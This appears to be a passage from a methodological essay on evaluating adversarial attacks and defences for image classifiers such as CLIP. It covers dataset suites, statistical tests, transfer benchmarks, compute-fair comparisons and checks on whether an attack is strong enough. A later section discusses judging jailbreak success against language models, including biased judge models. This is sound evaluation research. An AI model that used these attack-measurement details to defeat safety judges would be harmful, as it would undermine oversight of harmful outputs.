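Researchers who defend CLIP often test it on a standard suite of datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of 13 datasets, and Zhang and colleagues used the same 13. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) used 16, and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 16. These suites include everyday objects, pet breeds, cars, satellite images and microscope images of tissue.

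The table shows how much robust accuracy varied between datasets for one defence from each paper. The two newer defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and alter suspicious images just before CLIP classifies them. The results for Xing and colleagues' defence at 4/255 come from the supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*.

| Defence | Datasets | Limit | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
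| Schlarmann and colleagues | 13 | 4/255 | 2.6% | 74.4% | 32.4% |
| Xing and colleagues | 16 | 1/255 | 7.1% | 76.7% | 39.2% |
| Xing and colleagues | 16 | 4/255 | 2.4% | 52.4% | 20.6% |
| Nie and colleagues | 16 | 1/255 | 22.9% | 87.5% | 58.1% |

The highest result always comes from STL-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. In the 13-dataset suite, the lowest comes from photographs of 100 types of aircraft. In the 16-dataset suite, it comes from Country211, where CLIP has to name the country where a photograph was taken.

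These averages give equal weight to very different tasks. PCAM, the set of tissue images, has two classes, while ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000. A classifier that always gave the same label would have a robust accuracy of about 50% on PCAM and 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, however strong the attack. FARE's accuracy on PCAM was 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% with one, so it was probably giving almost every image the same label. Schlarmann and colleagues also had to drop one of their two attacks on PCAM, because it doesn't work with two classes.

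PCAM also affects the comparison of defences. FARE's average at 4/255 is 0.5 points higher than TeCoA's, but only 0.06 points higher without PCAM. If we treat the 13 datasets as a random sample, which they aren't, the standard error of the 0.5-point lead is about 0.9 points. The result at 2/255 is much more convincing, because FARE leads by 3.6 points on average and is ahead on 11 of the 13 datasets.

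A low robust accuracy may also mean that CLIP was bad at the task to begin with. With Xing and colleagues' defence, CLIP got 13.1% of Country211 right without an attack and 7.1% with one, so it kept about 54% of its accuracy. On satellite images, its accuracy fell from 53.2% to 12.2%, so it kept about 23%. The attack reduced accuracy proportionally more on the satellite images, even though robust accuracy was lower on Country211.

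Averaging targeted success rates over datasets would weight class pairs very unequally. PCAM has two class pairs and ImageNet-Sketch has 999,000, so each PCAM pair would count as much as about 500,000 ImageNet-Sketch pairs. A paper should report each dataset separately, with its number of classes and its accuracy before the attack. Zhang and colleagues report a 108% relative improvement in average robustness, which should also be broken down by dataset because a few datasets could account for much of the gain.

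### What more datasets can't fix

Testing on many datasets doesn't make up for a weak attack. Xing and colleagues reported 20.6% robust accuracy for their defence at a perturbation limit of 4/255, using a simpler attack than AutoAttack. When Nie and colleagues tested the defence with AutoAttack at the same limit, its robust accuracy averaged about 0.3% over the 16 datasets. The two papers seem to have used different versions of CLIP, but that is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

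Nie and colleagues' own results have a similar problem. At 1/255, their defended CLIP was more accurate on attacked images than on ordinary ones for four datasets, including Country211 (22.9% compared with 16.6%) and aircraft (31.2% compared with 22.7%). An attacker could have done better by leaving those images alone, so this can't have been the strongest attack. A plausible explanation is that the attack moves each image away from its true class, and the defence reverses the movement and overshoots.

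Using the same suite doesn't make results comparable either. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, FARE's average robust accuracy is 20.0% in Xing and colleagues' paper and 48.9% in Nie and colleagues'. Xing and colleagues trained FARE on a smaller dataset, which may explain part of the gap. But Nie and colleagues' attack lowered FARE's accuracy by only about one point, while Schlarmann and colleagues' attack, with twice the limit, lowered it by 15 points. Nie and colleagues may have built their adversarial examples on the original CLIP and then tested FARE on them, a transfer attack that would be much easier to withstand.

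The type of attack can also change the ranking. On ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues' defence scored 60.3% against an untargeted attack, while FARE scored 46.2%. Against a targeted version of the same attack, the two were nearly tied at 46.9% and 46.7%. For these defences, a targeted test on one dataset was more informative than a dozen more untargeted tests would have been.

### Datasets newer than the model

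"Zero-shot" means that CLIP had no training specific to the task, but it may have seen the test images, because its training data came from the web, where many standard datasets were already available. Wang and colleagues concluded that this overlap could explain at least part of CLIP's apparent robustness to unusual photographs.

One remedy is to use a dataset that came out after the model. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. Their detector uses CLIP to compare an image with ten descriptions, such as "An image with noise", and combines the similarities into a score for the likelihood that someone has tampered with the image. The attacks target four ordinary classifiers, not CLIP. The researchers tested the detector on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on StreetSurfaceVis, which has five classes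 of road surface and appeared after CLIP.

The detector had the best average result of those compared for three of the four classifiers. Its success on StreetSurfaceVis makes it less likely that it relies on images CLIP had already seen, although photographs can be older than the dataset that contains them. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the new dataset also has a different subject and far fewer classes. Models released since may have been trained on StreetSurfaceVis, so a tester should check the dataset's date against the model's training data.

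Krakover and colleagues also show that descriptions with similar meanings can perform differently. Of three such descriptions, two separated attacked images from ordinary ones well and one did so poorly, and they left the poor one out of the detector. If they used results on attacked images to choose the descriptions, the detector was partly fitted to those attacks, and only attacks that played no part in the choice could test it fairly.

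### Drawing the pairs

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a targeted attack makes CLIP confuse one kind of everyday object with another. The researcher should first choose datasets that fit the claim, including at least one newer than the model. One of the datasets could be Food101, which has photographs of 101 dishes. The steps below would be the same for the others.

The label set should include all the dishes for every attack, even if the researcher attacks only some of them, because a shorter list would make the attack look more effective than it is.

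Some labels overlap, however. Food101 has both "dumplings" and "gyoza", which are a kind of dumpling, and both "steak" and "filet mignon". An attack that changed CLIP's answer from "gyoza" to "dumplings" would count as a success even though the new answer was also right. The researcher could remove the broader label in each pair, along with its images, which leaves 99 dishes. If two labels are synonyms, one of them should be removed in the same way. The researcher has to choose which labels to remove before the attack, since someone who has seen the results could remove whichever labels made the attack fail.

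The researcher then sets aside 20 random dishes for developing the attack and never uses them as a source or target in the final test. Their names stay in the label set. The other 79 dishes form 6,162 ordered pairs.

The researcher can then stratify these pairs by similarity into the closest 5%, the next 25% and the remaining 70%. The similarities should come from a model other than the victim model, such as a text model unrelated to CLIP. If CLIP defined the groups, "similar" would partly mean "easy for CLIP to confuse", and the finding that similar pairs are easier to attack would be circular. Groups would also differ between victim models if each defined its own, which would make the models hard to compare.

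Drawing 40 pairs at random from each group and attacking ten images per pair takes 1,200 attempts. If success rates vary between pairs as much as in the previous section's example, the standard error of each group's success rate is about 4.5 points. The overall average again needs to be weighted by group size.

The researcher builds every adversarial example with one wording, such as "a photo of gyoza, a type of food", and then classifies it again with four other wordings chosen in advance. This takes almost no extra compute, because the images stay the same and CLIP only has to embed 99 new descriptions for each wording. The researcher can report the success rate for the original wording, and the average and lowest rates for the other four.

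Finally, the researcher should save the similarity between every altered image and every label, about 119,000 numbers for each wording. Readers can then calculate the success rate for any shorter label set without rerunning the attack.

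## Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

Whether four class pairs are enough depends on the claim. The table shows what evidence each of the four kinds of claim needs and what an author with a small study can safely write.

| Claim | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Wording for a small study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is possible | One success within the stated limits, on a case the model otherwise gets right | A mistake that also happens without the attack | "The attack can make this network classify a plane as a frog." |
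| A defence fails | Robust accuracy far below the published figure, on one of the defenders' datasets and within their limits | Success with larger changes than the defenders allowed | "The defence fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255." |
| One attack beats another | A lead on the same cases, with equal knowledge and computing time, that exceeds its uncertainty | Success rates from two papers with different set-ups | "The new attack did better on these four class pairs." |
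| The attack works in general | Results for randomly chosen class pairs, several types of victim model and datasets that differ in relevant ways | A high average over convenient cases | "The attack succeeded on 88% of attempts over these four class pairs." |

One success doesn't always prove that an attack is possible. Suppose 5% of networks trained on clean data classify a certain plane as a frog. A researcher who trains 20 networks on poisoned data should expect about one "success" even if the poisons do nothing. Poisoning studies therefore need some networks trained on clean data for comparison.

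Refuting a defence can take very few images. Suppose its developers reported a robust accuracy of 60%, and a critic attacks 50 random test images within the developers' perturbation limits. If the model still classifies 10 of them correctly, its estimated robust accuracy is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. Thousands more images would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't change the conclusion.

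No number of experiments can show that an attack works on "any image classifier", because that claim covers classifiers nobody has built yet. The author can instead limit the claim to a group the study sampled, such as undefended networks trained on ImageNet.

### A 4-point lead on four class pairs

In this invented example, a researcher compares a new attack with an old one on four randomly chosen class pairs, using 250 images per pair for each attack.

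| Class pair | New attack | Old attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 92% | +7 |
| B | 97% | 90% | +7 |
| C | 94% | 89% | +5 |
| D | 62% | 65% | −3 |
| Mean | 88% | 84% | +4 |

The usual binomial test pools the 1,000 attempts for each attack. The overall success rate is 86%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.86 × 0.14 × 2/1,000) = 0.0155, or 1.55 points

The new attack's 4-point lead is about 2.6 standard errors. If the attacks were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the new attack would also do better on new images from the same four pairs.

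If the researcher makes a claim about all the pairs in the dataset, the sample is four differences: 7, 7, 5 and −3. Their standard deviation is 4.76 points, which gives a standard error of 4.76/√4 = 2.38. With four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean of 4, from −3.6 to 11.6 points. The old attack could therefore be better on average over all pairs.

The next table shows how different designs would narrow this interval if the average lead stayed at 4 points and other pairs varied as much as these four. Part of the variation between the four differences comes from the choice of images. Excluding that part, the true lead has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points across pairs.

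| Design | Images per attack | Expected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pairs, 250 images each | 1,000 | −3.6 to 11.6 |
| 4 pairs, 1,000 images each | 4,000 | −2.5 to 10.5 |
| 16 pairs, 250 images each | 4,000 | 1.5 to 6.5 |
| 40 pairs, 25 images each | 1,000 | 0.9 to 7.1 |

Adding more randomly chosen class pairs would help most. The original 1,000 images would probably have been enough if the researcher had spread them over 40 pairs. A second dataset with four pairs would only have produced another uncertain comparison.

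The result for pair D may be due to chance, because its standard error is 4.3 points if the two attacks used different images. Using the same images for both attacks usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose only the new attack succeeds on 10 of the 250 images, only the old one succeeds on 18, and both give the same result on the rest. The standard error is then 2.1 points, so the researcher would need only about a quarter as many images per attack to get the same precision as with different images.

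Success rates near 100% also leave little room for improvement. On pair A, the old attack failed on only 8% of images, so no attack could beat it by more than 8 points. A tighter limit might show a larger difference, or even change which attack does better.

### Comparing attacks across datasets

Besides reporting each dataset separately, an author can combine the results by counting wins. If two attacks are equally good, the chance that one of them wins on all N datasets is

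p = 2 × 0.5^N

If one method wins on every dataset, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25 for three datasets, 0.06 for five and 0.03 for six. A count of wins therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold with fewer than six datasets.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends tests based on ranks and, for two methods, suggests the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight. Suppose the new attack leads by 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2 points on five datasets and trails by 1 point on a sixth. The Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.06, while a count of wins gives p = 0.22 because it treats the small loss like any other. With only three datasets, neither test can give a p-value below 0.25.

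For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. If three attacks finish in the same order on three datasets, this test gives p = 0.03. That suggests the attacks differ, but not which ones. One common follow-up test requires two average ranks to differ by at least

CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where k is the number of attacks, N is the number of datasets and q depends on k. For three attacks q is 2.34, so CD is 1.9 with three datasets. The test can then separate the best attack from the worst, which are two places apart, but not from the runner-up. For that, the order would have to be the same on 11 datasets. With ten attacks and three datasets, two attacks would need to be 7.8 places apart.

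Comparing every attack with every other one can also produce false positives. Twelve attacks make 66 comparisons, and at the 5% level about three would look significant even if all the attacks were equally good. The follow-up paper *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* describes how to adjust the p-values for this.

Rank tests also treat the datasets as independent, so they give too much weight to wins on similar ones such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With only three datasets, reporting that the attack led on all three, with an interval for each, is more informative than a rank test.

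### Victim models can matter more than another dataset

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, kept the dataset fixed and varied the victim models, testing 12 transfer attacks on 18 networks with 5,000 ImageNet images. Earlier studies had mostly used convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining local patterns. Yu and colleagues added transformers, which compare patches from across the image; spiking networks, which pass signals in pulses; and dynamic networks, which process selected parts of the image until the prediction is confident enough.

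The table shows average success rates for six of the attacks, all built on ResNet-50. The averages leave out ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | 3 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 4 spiking networks | 3 dynamic networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34% | 3% | 45% | 8% |
| TI | 29% | 5% | 48% | 26% |
| MI | 52% | 8% | 70% | 20% |
| IR | 59% | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| SGM | 71% | 16% | 69% | 24% |
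| LinBP | 80% | 11% | 83% | 23% |

LinBP beats SGM by 9 points on convolutional networks but loses by 5 on transformers. TI does worse than plain projected gradient descent (PGD) on convolutional networks but is the best of the six methods on dynamic networks. A study limited to convolutional networks would not have shown either reversal, however many datasets it used.

Counting wins across all 17 victim networks would also hide the pattern. LinBP wins on nine and SGM on eight, which looks like a tie, but SGM wins on every transformer.

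Which attack ranks higher can also depend on the summary statistic. LinBP's adversarial examples fooled an average of 8.3 of the 18 networks and SGM's fooled 7.7, but 1.2% of SGM's examples fooled all 18, compared with 0.5% of LinBP's. For the best combination of attack and source network, only 5.6% of examples fooled all 18.

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) trained 72 networks on three two-class tasks: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task they collected one set of images from Bing and another from Google. Attacks transferred better when the attacker and the victim used the same type of network, even if their training images came from different search engines. Attacks between different types of network mostly failed.

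However, transfer also depended on the task. Attacks transferred poorly between the bike classifiers and much better between those for men and women. This suggests that a new type of network can be a tougher test than more pictures of the same things, but a dataset with a different task may still change the result considerably.

Their study also shows why two-class tasks need results in both directions. When men made up only 20% of the victim model's training images, the best transfer attack easily got men classified as women, but getting women classified as men was very hard.

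Wang and colleagues also found large differences between types of victim in the 2026 transfer benchmark of more than 100 attacks. The next table shows average success rates for two targeted attacks built on ResNet-50.

| Attack | 7 undefended victims | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | 78% | 19% |
| OPS | 24% | 48% |

L2T succeeded 87% of the time against one defence but less than 3% of the time against each of the other four, so its average against the defences comes almost entirely from that one. The claim that L2T is the stronger targeted attack should therefore cover only undefended models.

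The full results also contradict part of the benchmark's summary. Wang and colleagues write that attacks designed for targeting generally did better in this test than adapted untargeted ones, and that Everywhere Attack did best. But Everywhere Attack averaged 41.3% over all 13 models, including ResNet-50, while L2T, an adapted untargeted attack, averaged 56.6%. The four attacks designed for targeting averaged 21%, and the five adapted ones averaged 32%. Readers can see this only because the paper gives the result for every attack and victim model.

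### Giving both attacks a fair chance

An attack can appear stronger than another because it was given more information. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks and retested one such comparison. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute models, had compared it with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models by first trying a transfer attack, then running Square Attack on the images where the transfer attack had failed.

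| Attack | Substitute models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 4 | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | 4 | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as the original Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as the combined attack. Repeating the original comparison on five more datasets wouldn't have revealed this.

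An attack that uses less information can also be a good baseline. In another test, the victim model returned its top class and its confidence in that class. An attack that ignored the confidence mostly beat two attacks that used it. Alecci and colleagues similarly found that simple changes, such as blurring an image or covering part of it, beat optimised attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task. Most of these wins came when the attacker and the victim used different types of network.

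A fair comparison also gives each attack similar computing time. Researchers often run each attack for the same number of steps, but a step can take much longer in one attack than in another. Suya and colleagues found that an attack called MIDI-FGSM performed slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps each. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it performed better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

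The same issue affects the 2026 benchmark. Ten of the 21 later gradient-based attacks had a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM, which dates from 2021. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that earlier papers made unfair comparisons. They may be right, but they gave every untargeted attack ten steps. VMI-FGSM calculates gradients at several nearby points in each step, so it probably used more computing time than some of the attacks it beat.

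Running time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, so another option is to count how often an attack uses the model. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) does this for 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It counts every forward pass, which gives the model's output, and every backward pass, which gives the gradient. An attack must stop when it reaches the limit on passes, and the benchmark keeps the best adversarial example the attack has found by then.

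They also avoid comparing attacks at a single perturbation limit. For each attack a, they measure the area A_a under the curve of robust accuracy as the limit rises from zero to ε₀. A stronger attack gives a smaller area. They then combine all the attacks by taking the smallest successful change for each image, and choose ε₀ as the limit at which this combined attack leaves no image correctly classified. The score is

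optimality = (ρε₀ − A_a)/(ρε₀ − A_best)

where ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and A_best is the area for the combined attack. Suppose ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 1, A_a is 0.45 and A_best is 0.30. The optimality is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%.

This is fairer than comparing attacks at one convenient limit, but the score depends on the other attacks in the benchmark. If they all miss the same adversarial examples, a weak attack can still score close to 100%. The overall ranking also averages the scores over models, which could hide reversals like those Yu and colleagues found.

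Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the attacks they tested, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. A researcher who reimplements a rival attack should therefore check that the reimplementation reproduces the published success rate before claiming to beat the attack.

### Many datasets can repeat the same error

If the attack is weak, extra datasets can make a wrong result look more certain. Suppose a model has adversarial examples within the limit for 95% of images, but the attack finds them for only 35%. The researcher will report a robust accuracy of 65% instead of 5%. If the same thing happens on ten datasets, the average will still be 65%, with a small error bar. The error bar covers only the choice of images and datasets, not the attack's failure to find adversarial examples.

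DEEPSEC is a 2019 platform for comparing many attacks and defences. The main complaint in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) is that DEEPSEC's developers built adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested them on defended ones. They therefore measured how well the defences withstood transfer attacks, but described the results as white-box robustness.

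Some of the attacks were also too weak. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, while Carlini reached 66% on the same model with his own version. When he ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks vary this much, single runs would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant. The diffusion-based attack varied far less, giving almost the same result with three seeds, so researchers should measure the variation for each attack.

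DEEPSEC also compared two attacks on different sets of images, which made a one-step attack appear to beat its multi-step version against one defence, by 39% to 16.3%. The 39% was the success rate on the 134 images where the one-step attack had already fooled the undefended model, while the 16.3% was the rate on all 1,000 images. The one-step attack therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the multi-step attack on about 163.

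Averaging over attacks is another mistake, because a real attacker would use the attack that works best. If four attacks leave a defence with robust accuracies of 90%, 85%, 80% and 5%, the average is 65%, but the defence's robust accuracy is at most 5%. It could be lower, since different attacks may succeed on different images.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to check whether an attack is strong enough. They modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each image, then see whether the attack finds one. For most networks, the test has five steps:

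1. Make slightly altered copies of a test image, some well inside the perturbation limit and some exactly at it.
2. Run the copies through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attack the original image on this modified network. Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, so a strong attack should succeed.
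5. Try random changes as well, with about as many attempts as the attack makes. If they succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13. For one defence, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images. They found that some of the network's settings kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

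Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. In one, the attack tried to change the model's answer even when that answer was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected mistakes. The test didn't detect this because its modified model starts with the right answer for every image. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

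An attack can also break the defence and still fail the test. Four of the improved attacks did, which suggests that even stronger ones may exist. A failed test therefore means that the reported robustness can't be trusted, but the defence may still be good.

### When the measure of success can be wrong

With an image classifier, anyone can check whether the predicted class is wrong. An attack's success is harder to define for a language model that writes free text. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless.

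More test cases don't correct a biased judge. If the judge wrongly labels 10% of harmless answers as harmful, an attack that never works will appear to succeed about 10% of the time on every dataset. If a defence uses the same judge to block answers, it will look perfect, because every answer the judge would label harmful has already been blocked. Before adding datasets, a researcher should have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, although Rando and colleagues warn that people without expert knowledge also struggle to recognise dangerous instructions.

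Companies may also update a commercial model without announcing it. If a researcher tests one attack in March and another in June, a difference in the results could come from an update to the model. Running both attacks in random order over the same few days would largely avoid this.

Rando and colleagues recommend that authors say whether they want to expose a real security problem or advance scientific understanding. A few clear examples can be enough to expose a serious vulnerability, even if nobody can measure exactly how often it occurs. For scientific work, they favour narrow problems with precise definitions, which let researchers compare methods properly.

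### Questions for reviewers and tables for authors

A reviewer can save everyone work by asking about breadth last:

1. What exactly does the paper claim, and for which models, classes and images?
2. Is the measure of success reliable, and does every attack stay within the stated limits?
3. If the paper proposes a defence, did the authors design an attack against that defence, and can it find planted adversarial examples?
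4. If the paper compares attacks, did they have the same images, knowledge and computing time?
5. How did the authors choose the class pairs, victim models and datasets, and did they report all of them?
6. Does the error bar include everything that the claim generalises over, such as class pairs as well as images?
7. Which single extra experiment could change the conclusion, and could the authors narrow the claim instead?

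Authors can answer most of these questions in advance by publishing four tables, in an appendix if necessary:

- **Class pairs:** the number of attempts and successes for every pair tested, including those on which the attack failed.
- **Victims and datasets:** accuracy before and under attack for every combination, with the model used to build a transfer attack listed separately.
- **Perturbation limits:** the success rate at several limits, including at least one where the attacks don't all reach 100%.
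- **Computing:** the number of steps, queries and random restarts, the running time, the hardware and the version of the code for each attack.

Researchers should release a file with one row per attempt, giving the image, source class, target class, victim model, seed and result. Readers can then compare two attacks on the same images, recalculate the error bars and check whether a few class pairs account for most of one attack's lead over the other.
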